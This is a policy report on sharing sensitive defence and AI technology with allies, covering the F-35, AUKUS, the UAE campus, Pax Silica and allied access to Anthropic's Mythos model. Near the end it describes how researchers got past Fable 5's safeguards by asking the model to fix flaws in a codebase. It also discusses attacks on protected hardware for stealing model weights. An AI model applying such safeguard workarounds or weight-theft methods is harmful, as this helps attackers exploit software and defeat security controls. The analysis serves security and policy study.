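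A smaller theft in Australia shows that sensitive data can reach firms far down a supply chain. The victim was an aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. HR Career's *Defence theft detailed* quotes a description of the firm as "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contracts. IBTimes UK's *A hacker stole secrets about fighter jets, bomb kits and more* reports that an intruder entered through a flaw in the firm's helpdesk portal in July 2016 and began copying data two weeks later. The firm had not updated the software for 12 months. It discovered the breach in November.

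The intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including data on the F-35, the P-8 maritime patrol aircraft and Australian warships. When the details became public in October 2017, iTnews reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's Five Eyes agency, suspected a group working for a state. The firm had only one person working on IT, and some of its internet services still used default passwords such as "admin", which would have been an even easier way in.

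An official spokesperson called the data commercially sensitive but unclassified, according to SBS's *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*. Some of it was still subject to ITAR, the American rules on arms exports, and the firm had ITAR certification. Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* quotes the agency's Mitchell Clarke as saying that an application was usually "two or three pages" and asked only basic security questions. He wanted government contracts to specify the protections suppliers must have.

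Australia had been in Five Eyes for 60 years by then, but the United States could have learned almost nothing about this firm from Australia's record of protecting intercepted messages. A lead state that admits an ally to an AI project also has to know which contractors the ally will use, and whether anyone has inspected them.

Hardware can go missing too. In May 2026, a cockpit canopy and a weapons-bay door from an F-35 left Australia for the United States with UPS but ended up in Hong Kong. China's government now has them, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *China reportedly holds F-35 parts diverted to Hong Kong* (Weber, 2026). Nobody has publicly explained how this happened. Politico's sources said the parts contained stealth technology, but Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, denied that they were sensitive. The F-35 programme office described them as "unserviceable",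 according to *F-35 Spare Parts Diverted to Hong Kong, Prompting U.S. and Australian Investigations* (Gray, 2026), but someone could still analyse a broken canopy to learn what it is made of.

An American carrier was transporting the parts for Lockheed, so it would be hard to blame this on an ally's poor security. But the parts would not have needed to cross the Pacific if Australia had not been flying the aircraft.

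### Why partners did not get the source code

The F-35 depends on millions of lines of code. Partners receive software that runs on the aircraft, but not the source code, the readable text that programmers write and edit. An engineer with the source code could see how the aircraft combines signals from its sensors and decides what it has detected. An enemy could use this to hide from the aircraft or deceive it. If each partner held a copy, a thief could target the least protected one.

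The United States had other reasons for refusing. A single version is easier to test and maintain than nine national ones, and controlling upgrades brings business to American companies and gives Washington influence over the buyers.

Britain objected to that influence and wanted what it called operational sovereignty, the ability to use, maintain and upgrade its aircraft without asking permission. In March 2006, Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the necessary technology. The threat was not entirely convincing, because Britain was planning new aircraft carriers and had no good alternative to fly from them. In May, President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would get the sovereignty it wanted, and Britain signed up to the next phase in December.

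The agreement did not give Britain the source code. In November 2009, an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would get it, and that the United States would make software changes at its own facility and distribute them. Britain, Australia and other partners later ran laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where their staff prepare data files listing the radars and missiles the aircraft may encounter. These partners can therefore adapt the aircraft to their own needs without seeing or changing most of its software.

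A similar arrangement might suit an AI coalition. Allied staff could adapt a model for their own armed forces on the provider's premises, using their own data, while the weights and training methods stayed there. This would give them more than ordinary hosted access, but it would not remove the dependence that Britain complained about. In March 2025, after the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European commentators worried that Washington could disable their countries' F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". The programme office denied that one existed, but an air force's F-35s would still become less and less useful if it could not get new software and spare parts.

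### The removal of Turkey

Turkey was one of the original partners and planned to buy 100 F-35s. In 2017, it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system that uses radar to find and track aircraft. The first parts arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later, the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme.

The main fear was that, if Turkey operated both systems, its S-400 radars could observe F-35s taking off, landing and training every day, and record how visible they were from different distances and angles. Russian technicians who helped maintain the radars might then obtain the recordings. Even perfect vetting of Turkish staff would not have prevented this, because no Turkish official would have needed to hand over documents.

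Turkey said it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's systems and proposed a joint technical group to examine the danger. Some observers pointed out that Russia already had S-400s in Syria, near where Israel flew its F-35s. However, a radar crew learns much more from a friendly aircraft whose position it knows than from occasional glimpses of one evading detection.

Removing Turkey from the F-35 programme was expensive because Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts, including centre fuselages. The Pentagon estimated moving the work would cost $500 million to $600 million. It hoped to finish by March 2020, but some Turkish companies kept delivering parts until 2022 under contracts the programme decided to honour. The United States therefore relied on Turkish parts for up to three years after deciding that Turkey was too risky to own the aircraft. The lead state could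 reduce this problem by requiring a second supplier for every important part from the start, though more companies would then have access to the designs.

The United States kept the aircraft it had built for Turkey, which were still on American soil, and sent the Turkish pilots and mechanics home. But it could not take back what Turkish companies had learned about making large, precise aircraft parts. Turkish Aerospace Industries, which made the fuselages, went on to build Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024. It is hard to say how much the F-35 work contributed, since the company also had decades of experience with the older F-16. Turkey did not leave with the F-35's source code, because it had never been given it. Withholding the most sensitive part of a technology limits what former members can keep, as well as what careless members can leak.

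Turkey's expulsion from the F-35 programme came before any of the jets were based there, so it probably prevented the leak that Washington feared. It was much slower to change Turkish policy. Holland and Pamuk (2026) report in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* that buying the S-400 also brought American sanctions, but Turkey kept the system for more than seven years. On 1 December 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 so that it could buy F-35s. *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Turkish embassy did not immediately comment.

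Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that Turkey wants to return to the programme and receive its original 100 aircraft. American officials would have to certify to Congress that the country no longer has the S-400 before any transfer, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says Turkey will drop S-400s as it seeks 100 F-35s* (2026). This is a good entry condition because it addresses the specific danger and inspectors can check it. It is much harder to verify whether Turkey would stay close enough to its allies to be trusted for the decades an F-35 remains in service.

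### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS has two "pillars". Under Pillar I, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other technology, including AI, quantum devices, hypersonic missiles and undersea drones. Both need companies in the three countries to exchange technical data, and under ITAR an American company normally needs a licence to export a controlled item or show the data to a foreigner. The recipient also needs American consent to pass either on, much as under originator control. Licences could take months, and British and Australian officials had complained about them for years.

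In December 2023, Congress agreed to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from most licences required under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) if their export controls were comparable to the American ones. The State Department confirmed in August 2024 that they were, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It applies only to approved companies and government bodies in the three countries. The Australian government expected it to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that were subject to ITAR.

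To qualify for an exemption from US export licensing, Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to supply certain controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia or pass on technology previously exported from Australia without a permit. Another 2024 law restricted former defence staff from working for foreign armed forces. Britain relied largely on its National Security Act 2023, which created offences of obtaining protected information or trade secrets for a foreign power. Both countries also removed most of their own licensing requirements for trade within AUKUS.

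Australian universities worried that the new rules would make it harder to work with foreign colleagues, so the government exempted fundamental research, as well as supplies to citizens of about two dozen friendly countries. An AI coalition would face a bigger version of this problem because many leading AI researchers studied in China.

The United States published a list of technologies that the exemption does not cover, which still need a licence even for approved companies in Britain and Australia. It includes many long-range missiles, nuclear weapons technology, and some stealth and countermeasure technology. Companies complained that the list included some of the work AUKUS was supposed to speed up. Hypersonic missiles, for instance, are a goal of Pillar II, but much missile technology remains on the list.

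Entry conditions make a leak less likely, while exclusions limit the damage it can do. The weak ally in the earlier example, with a 0.25 chance of losing secrets worth 100 points, has an expected loss of 25 points. If new laws and inspections cut that chance to 0.10, the expected loss falls to 10. If the lead state instead withholds the technology responsible for 80 of the 100 points, it falls to 5, and doing both reduces it to 2. These numbers are invented, and withholding looks better here partly because they leave out what the ally could have contributed with full access. Stricter security at the ally's end doesn't sacrifice that contribution, but it takes time and the lead state has less control over it.

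AUKUS's entry conditions also deal mainly with the law. The threat of prison may deter an engineer from selling missile designs, but it doesn't fix outdated helpdesk software at a subcontractor. The small Australian firm that lost F-35 data already had American certification. Before relying on an ally's new laws, the lead state would want someone to test the networks of the companies that will hold the technology.

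### Whether to bring in Japan

Japan is the strongest candidate to join Pillar II. It has excellent robotics and materials companies, and the United States already trusts it with some advanced weapons technology. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries assembles F-35s at a plant near Nagoya, although Japan was not one of the F-35 programme's original partners. In April 2024, the AUKUS defence ministers said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar II projects. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, stressed that this meant individual projects, with no plan to make Japan a full member.

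The main doubts were about security, as with proposals to add Japan to Five Eyes. In 2023, the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese military hackers had got deep into Japan's classified defence networks in 2020. The Americans discovered the intrusion and sent the head of the NSA to Tokyo to warn the government. The newspaper's sources said Japan's defences were still not good enough a year later. Japan's government said it had not confirmed any leak.

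Vetting was another weakness. Japan's existing secrecy law covered defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism, and most people cleared under it were officials. Engineers working on commercial technology with military uses generally had no clearance to show a foreign partner. Japanese business groups wanted a new system because companies were missing out on international work.

In May 2024, parliament passed a law protecting important economic secrets, such as weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains. The law took effect a year later. It allows the government to clear employees of private companies after checking their criminal records, debts, drinking habits and family members' nationalities, among other things. Employees have to consent to the checks, and anyone who leaks a secret can go to prison for up to five years.

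This should make betrayal by insiders less likely, but the breach that had worried the Americans was a network intrusion. In May 2025, Japan passed a separate law that allows the authorities to monitor some communications for signs of attack and disable hostile servers. The full system is due to start by 2027. Both laws make Japan a better candidate than it was in 2023, but it will take several years of inspections and attempted attacks to find out whether its networks are secure.

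By late 2026, it was also uncertain how much Japan would gain from joining. In September, Edel's *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) judged that the partnership had built a framework but had yet to show that it would work in practice. In December, ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) credited Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation but said people would judge it by whether it delivered military capabilities. Japan might therefore lose little by joining one project at a time. In 2024, the three governments were already discussing working with Japan to make their naval drones operate together. Such a project would expose few of the technologies on the excluded list, and the partners could see how well Japanese companies protected the data before offering anything more sensitive.

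## American chips and models in allied data centres

An American company that runs a frontier model in an ally's data centre gets electricity, money and computing capacity that may be hard to find at home, but it also has one more site to defend. The data centre needs the model's weights to run it, whereas the F-35's partners can fly the aircraft without its source code. In January 2025, the US government set general rules on which countries could host this work, but it abandoned them four months later and has mostly dealt with countries separately since.

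### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the rule expanded controls on chips, added controls on model weights, and set security requirements for storing advanced AI chips.

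Companies in 18 favoured allies could import chips with few limits. These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips between 2025 and 2027 under ordinary licences, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with the United States.

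Cloud companies could exceed these limits if BIS approved them. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country, so no government outside that group could seize more than a small part of the company's machines.

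The rule would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and exempted models that anyone can download. American companies could keep closed weights in countries outside the 18 only in data centres that met standards for matters such as network security, physical protection and staff vetting. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three of its requirements, according to its *Advanced Compute Resources*.

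On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and the bureau promised a replacement, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined relations with other countries.

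The best argument for the rule was that chips do not always stay in the country that imports them. Smugglers appear to have sent servers to China through Malaysia, which was in the capped group. A cap limits how many chips smugglers can divert even if nobody catches them. The chance to double the cap also gave governments a reason to improve their security. And a published rule treats similar countries alike, while separate deals may favour whichever government can invest the most.

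But the groups were crude. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states belong to NATO and the European Union, yet none was among the 18. Being in the favoured group was also weak evidence that any particular building in a country was secure. Australia was in the group, but a small Australian engineering firm had lost F-35 data after leaving its software without updates for a year.

Microsoft and Nvidia objected that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. That risk was limited because Huawei makes so few AI chips, but governments that resented the cap might have considered switching once Huawei had more to sell. A better rule would probably have kept the conditions on data centres and loosened the limits on friendly countries. The administration instead dropped the whole rule, though it kept the power to restrict models, which it used against two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

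### A campus in the United Arab Emirates

Two days after the administration announced the rescission, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in a country whose chip imports the rule would have capped. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the planned 5-gigawatt campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use as much power as a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). American companies have a clear reason to be interested, because getting a grid connection at home can take years.

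G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The American companies would therefore run the cluster but depend on a company controlled by one of the UAE's most senior security officials to build it.

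The United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so this approval alone probably exceeded the three-year allowance the Diffusion Rule had set for the whole country.

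Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has since signed a series of new agreements in Abu Dhabi, and that funds from the region were discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI might hesitate to shut down a site after a security breach if the host government were also a large shareholder and customer, although buying shares would not give an investor OpenAI's model weights.

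Inspectors can check whether G42 still has its chips by counting them. Controlling model weights is harder, and the announced terms do not settle whether OpenAI may keep the weights of its best models in Abu Dhabi. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If the campus runs those models, their weights will have to be there. OpenAI could instead run older models in Abu Dhabi and use models running in the United States to answer the most demanding requests. This would expose less but make the campus less valuable to both sides.

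The campus also needs protection from missiles. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces. In March, it damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

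By September, the plan had changed from a single campus to what would probably be a network of data centres around the country, sources told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the project across several data centres limits what one attack can destroy, but every extra site with a copy of the weights makes theft easier. The operators could reduce the risk of theft by keeping frontier weights at one well-protected site and using the others for less sensitive work.

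The first phase was still due to go ahead at the original location, with some changes to protect it from air attack. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, were still expected to operate in 2026.

The United Arab Emirates is an undemocratic federation of hereditary monarchies that has no political parties and imprisons critics, so it would struggle to meet Amodei's requirement that coalition members reject AI-powered repression. In Aschenbrenner's proposal, it could at most join the outer ring. But a site that runs frontier models must hold secrets that members of the outer ring are not supposed to have.

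A monarchy may guard a data centre as well as any democracy. The greater danger is that its ruler could order the centre seized, as Amodei has warned, and no independent court or parliament could stop him. If relations worsened, American companies could move some of their work elsewhere, but not quickly. The larger the centre's share of the world's computing power, the more the United States would lose by punishing the host country.

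### Pax Silica

The United States has been just as flexible about democracy in Pax Silica, a group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration. In October 2026, the State Department welcomed Paraguay as the 26th signatory, according to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). The member countries are now:

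- in the Americas, the United States, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay
- in Europe, Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden
- in the Middle East, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific, Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea

The European Commission has also signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the European Union (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan takes part but has not signed. Kazakhstan and Singapore also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

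Pax Silica members mainly share plans and investment. The founding declaration is not binding, so signing it gives a country no right to chips, hosted access to models, or model weights. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which the United States makes a separate agreement with each partner to use that partner's strengths. Because the agreements are separate, admitting Paraguay need not expose anything Japan has supplied. The United States shares intelligence with countries outside Five Eyes in a similar way.

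Bean found few tangible results after the group's second summit, in June 2026. The State Department has announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much the government had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would compare shipping records and customs declarations and flag suspicious shipments for inspection. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. It would help most in places that smugglers already use, such as Malaysia, which has not joined the group.

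On 15 November 2026, ten members made a further commitment on security, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the ten would have faced caps under the Diffusion Rule. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

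The signatories agreed on what kinds of technology and infrastructure to protect, and called for stronger enforcement of national rules, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They define sensitive technology to include software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage, which seems broad enough to cover both model weights and algorithmic secrets. They also want to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, and one of five proposed working groups would deal with security and resilience.

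The Pax Silica declaration creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Australia had to change its laws before the United States exempted it from most arms export licences under AUKUS, whereas a country can sign the Pax Silica declaration without changing anything. An American company would therefore still need to inspect a data centre in a member country when deciding whether to put its model weights there.

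### Security levels and isolated facilities

Such an inspection can use RAND's five security levels as a scale. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop and roughly what resources they have.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
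| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence services on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A host government has advantages that these budgets do not include. It can send police into the building, cut the power, or pressure local technicians and their families. A building in Abu Dhabi might therefore be less secure than an identical one in Texas. No AI company is known to have reached level five, even at home. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

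The simplest strong protection is to cut the data centre off from the internet. Remote intruders then have no direct way in, but an employee can still carry out a storage device, and a supplier can still tamper with equipment before delivery. An isolated data centre cannot serve customers elsewhere, which would defeat much of the purpose of Stargate UAE. Isolation suits an army or ministry that wants to run a model in its own buildings. Google began offering its Gemini models for isolated machines on customers' premises in August 2025, so some closed weights have already left their makers' buildings.

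A compromise is to keep the data centre connected but limit how fast data can leave it. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the data centre can send out only 100 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights would take almost four months, during which security staff could notice the theft and the release of newer models could make the weights less valuable. The same connection could carry text answers to hundreds of users at once, but not to a whole country. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Such limits do little against distillation, because the thief wants the model's answers rather than its weights, and the limits cannot stop anyone from removing a disk.

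### Encryption inside the chip

Companies can encrypt weights on disks and on the way to a chip, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside protected hardware designed to hide them from the people who run the machine. Before sending the decryption key, the model's owner checks that the hardware is genuine and running approved software. This check, called attestation, relies on the hardware's own secret key.

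If this worked perfectly, OpenAI could run a model on machines in Abu Dhabi without trusting the local technicians. It could also withdraw the model later by refusing to send the key the next time the machines started up, so placing the weights in the data centre would be closer to offering hosted access.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100, and its newer Blackwell chips extend it to groups of chips working together, which frontier models need because they are too large for one chip. Even with this protection, a flaw in the approved software could let an intruder copy the weights, and an authorised user could distil the model.

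Physical access is a bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and used it to recover secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. With these keys they could fake attestation, including for Nvidia's chips, so a model's owner might send the decryption key to a machine that was not protecting the model.

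Intel and AMD do not design these protections to withstand this kind of physical attack. A remote hacker would need help on site to carry it out, but a host government could open a server whenever it liked. Sealed cabinets, cameras and American guards would make this harder to do unnoticed, but would not stop a government that no longer cared whether the United States found out.

### Dividing the weights among states

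Forethought's plan would give each founding state part of the encrypted weights so that none could take the model alone. The coalition could achieve the same thing by dividing the decryption key instead, using a method called secret sharing. It might create nine shares and require any six to rebuild the key. Someone with only five shares would learn nothing about the key.

While the weights are in storage, splitting the key among the states is much safer than giving each state a readable copy. Suppose that nine states each have a 5% chance of leaking what they hold, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is about 37% if each state has a full copy of the weights. If each has one share of the key instead, the chance that a thief gets the six shares needed is about one in a million.

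Under divided custody, the states must normally combine their shares before running the model, because the chips need readable weights. After that, the weights are only as safe as the data centre that uses them. Divided custody can stop one government from starting the model alone, but not from copying the weights while the model runs on its territory. The states could agree to release their shares only to chips that passed attestation. This would help against a dishonest operator, but a government able to fake the attestation could still get the shares.

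Cryptographers can run a model while each of its weights stays divided among several computers, but this is extremely slow. In a 2023 experiment, a model with 7 billion weights, tiny by frontier standards, took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a word. Researchers have since found faster methods, but nobody is known to run a frontier model this way.

A coalition could instead divide the model by layers, the successive stages of its calculations, and put some in each country. With five countries and 20 milliseconds for each transfer between them, every token would take at least a tenth of a second. That is tolerable for a conversation but slow for an AI agent that writes thousands of tokens before it acts. A thief who broke into one site would get only a fifth of the weights. However, any of the five governments, or a saboteur, could stop the model by shutting down one site.

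## Allied access to American frontier models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving outside organisations hosted access to a model it considered too dangerous for general release. By June, it was admitting organisations in allied countries, and the US government was deciding whether they could keep their access. This was the first practical test of whether the United States would share its most capable models with allies when every new user made a leak more likely. However, the programme was not designed as a democratic alliance, and Anthropic chose most of the participants.

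### Project Glasswing

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code attackers use to take advantage of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

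Defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws in software, but attackers can use it to find the same flaws and break in. On 7 April, Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that could use it for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined as launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also took part. They used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them needed a copy of the weights.

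Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

Allies had little part in the programme at first. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that it had started with only American participants. A few governments, including Britain's, could evaluate the model.

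### A leak on the first day

A few unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing an anonymous source and documents it had seen. The users belonged to a private online chat group, and one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this person's access only partly explains the leak. The group also guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. So a breach at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another. As with the stolen F-35 data, the weak points were firms that few people would have thought held the secret.

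The outsiders had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later, so Anthropic had either not noticed them or not yet managed to remove them. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access, and that every addition to the group made a leak more likely. He also believed China must already have gained access, though the only evidence he offered was that a chat group had done so.

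Lindner is right about the general effect of adding members, but the April leak is a poor example of it. The contractor worked for Anthropic, not for one of the partners. Anthropic would have used contractors even if it had admitted no partners, and the same person might still have found the model. The leak therefore corresponds to a risk that a coalition's lead state would face even without other members.

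The estimates of how often people leak secrets would not have predicted it either. At Grimes's rate, 5,000 people would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of causing a leak on the first day. But letting friends try a new model takes much less motivation than whistleblowing or spying. A coalition that shares hosted access would probably have many more casual leaks like this than leaks of weights or training methods.

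A leak of hosted access usually does less damage than a leak of weights, but a model that writes exploits can do harm quickly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An intruder who used two weeks of access to find flaws would still know them after the account was closed, and could use them until somebody repaired the software.

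### Opening the programme to allies

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many supply power, water, health care or communications, or maintain software that such suppliers depend on. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

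Anthropic would not name the countries. The Australian trade publication IDM reported that the *Financial Times* had listed 14: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and India. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the newspaper also reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

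Suppose, using invented numbers, that each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. To keep the risk at 40% after the expansion, Anthropic's security requirements would have to cut the average member's risk to about 0.25%. That may be possible for a bank, but it is a lot to ask of a water company or a small charity that maintains free software.

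The US government soon asked Anthropic to remove one of the new members, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile phone company, because of alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied immediately. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, found that the company's business in China had only seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024. But its parent, SK Group, has large interests there, including in semiconductors.

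SK Telecom denied having any ties to China, but its own filings list an investment of about $17 million in a joint venture it formed with the state-owned company China Unicom. Still, an old joint venture is weak evidence that a company would give China access to an American model. SK Hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group, received access in the same expansion.

Anthropic and the US government seem to have applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether an organisation could protect its account, and its general ownership rule excludes only firms with majority owners in places like China. American officials looked at the wider business interests of the corporate group. A coalition would have to agree on one test in advance, or its members could lose access for reasons they had no chance to address.

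### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block most dangerous requests. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

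Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The restriction was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off American companies, including those using Mythos to repair their software. A US official confirmed the letter to the press, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence without creating a rule for the whole industry. He relied on two powers:

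- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers several parts of the order new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it did not already have that power. No earlier order of this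 kind had covered all foreigners, regardless of their country or intended use of the item.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

The directive was much cruder than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had abandoned a year earlier and which would have let American companies keep the weights of their best models in Britain or Japan. The directive barred even a British official from asking one of the two models a question. It restricted hosted access as strictly as possession of the technology, and allies as strictly as China.

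The reported trigger was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a leak by an ally. Amazon researchers found they could get the model to look for vulnerabilities by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with administration officials himself. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and was one of the first Glasswing partners, so the warning came from a member of the group. Five Eyes members have likewise helped each other find spies.

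Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any such technique. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that models like Mythos were "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good".

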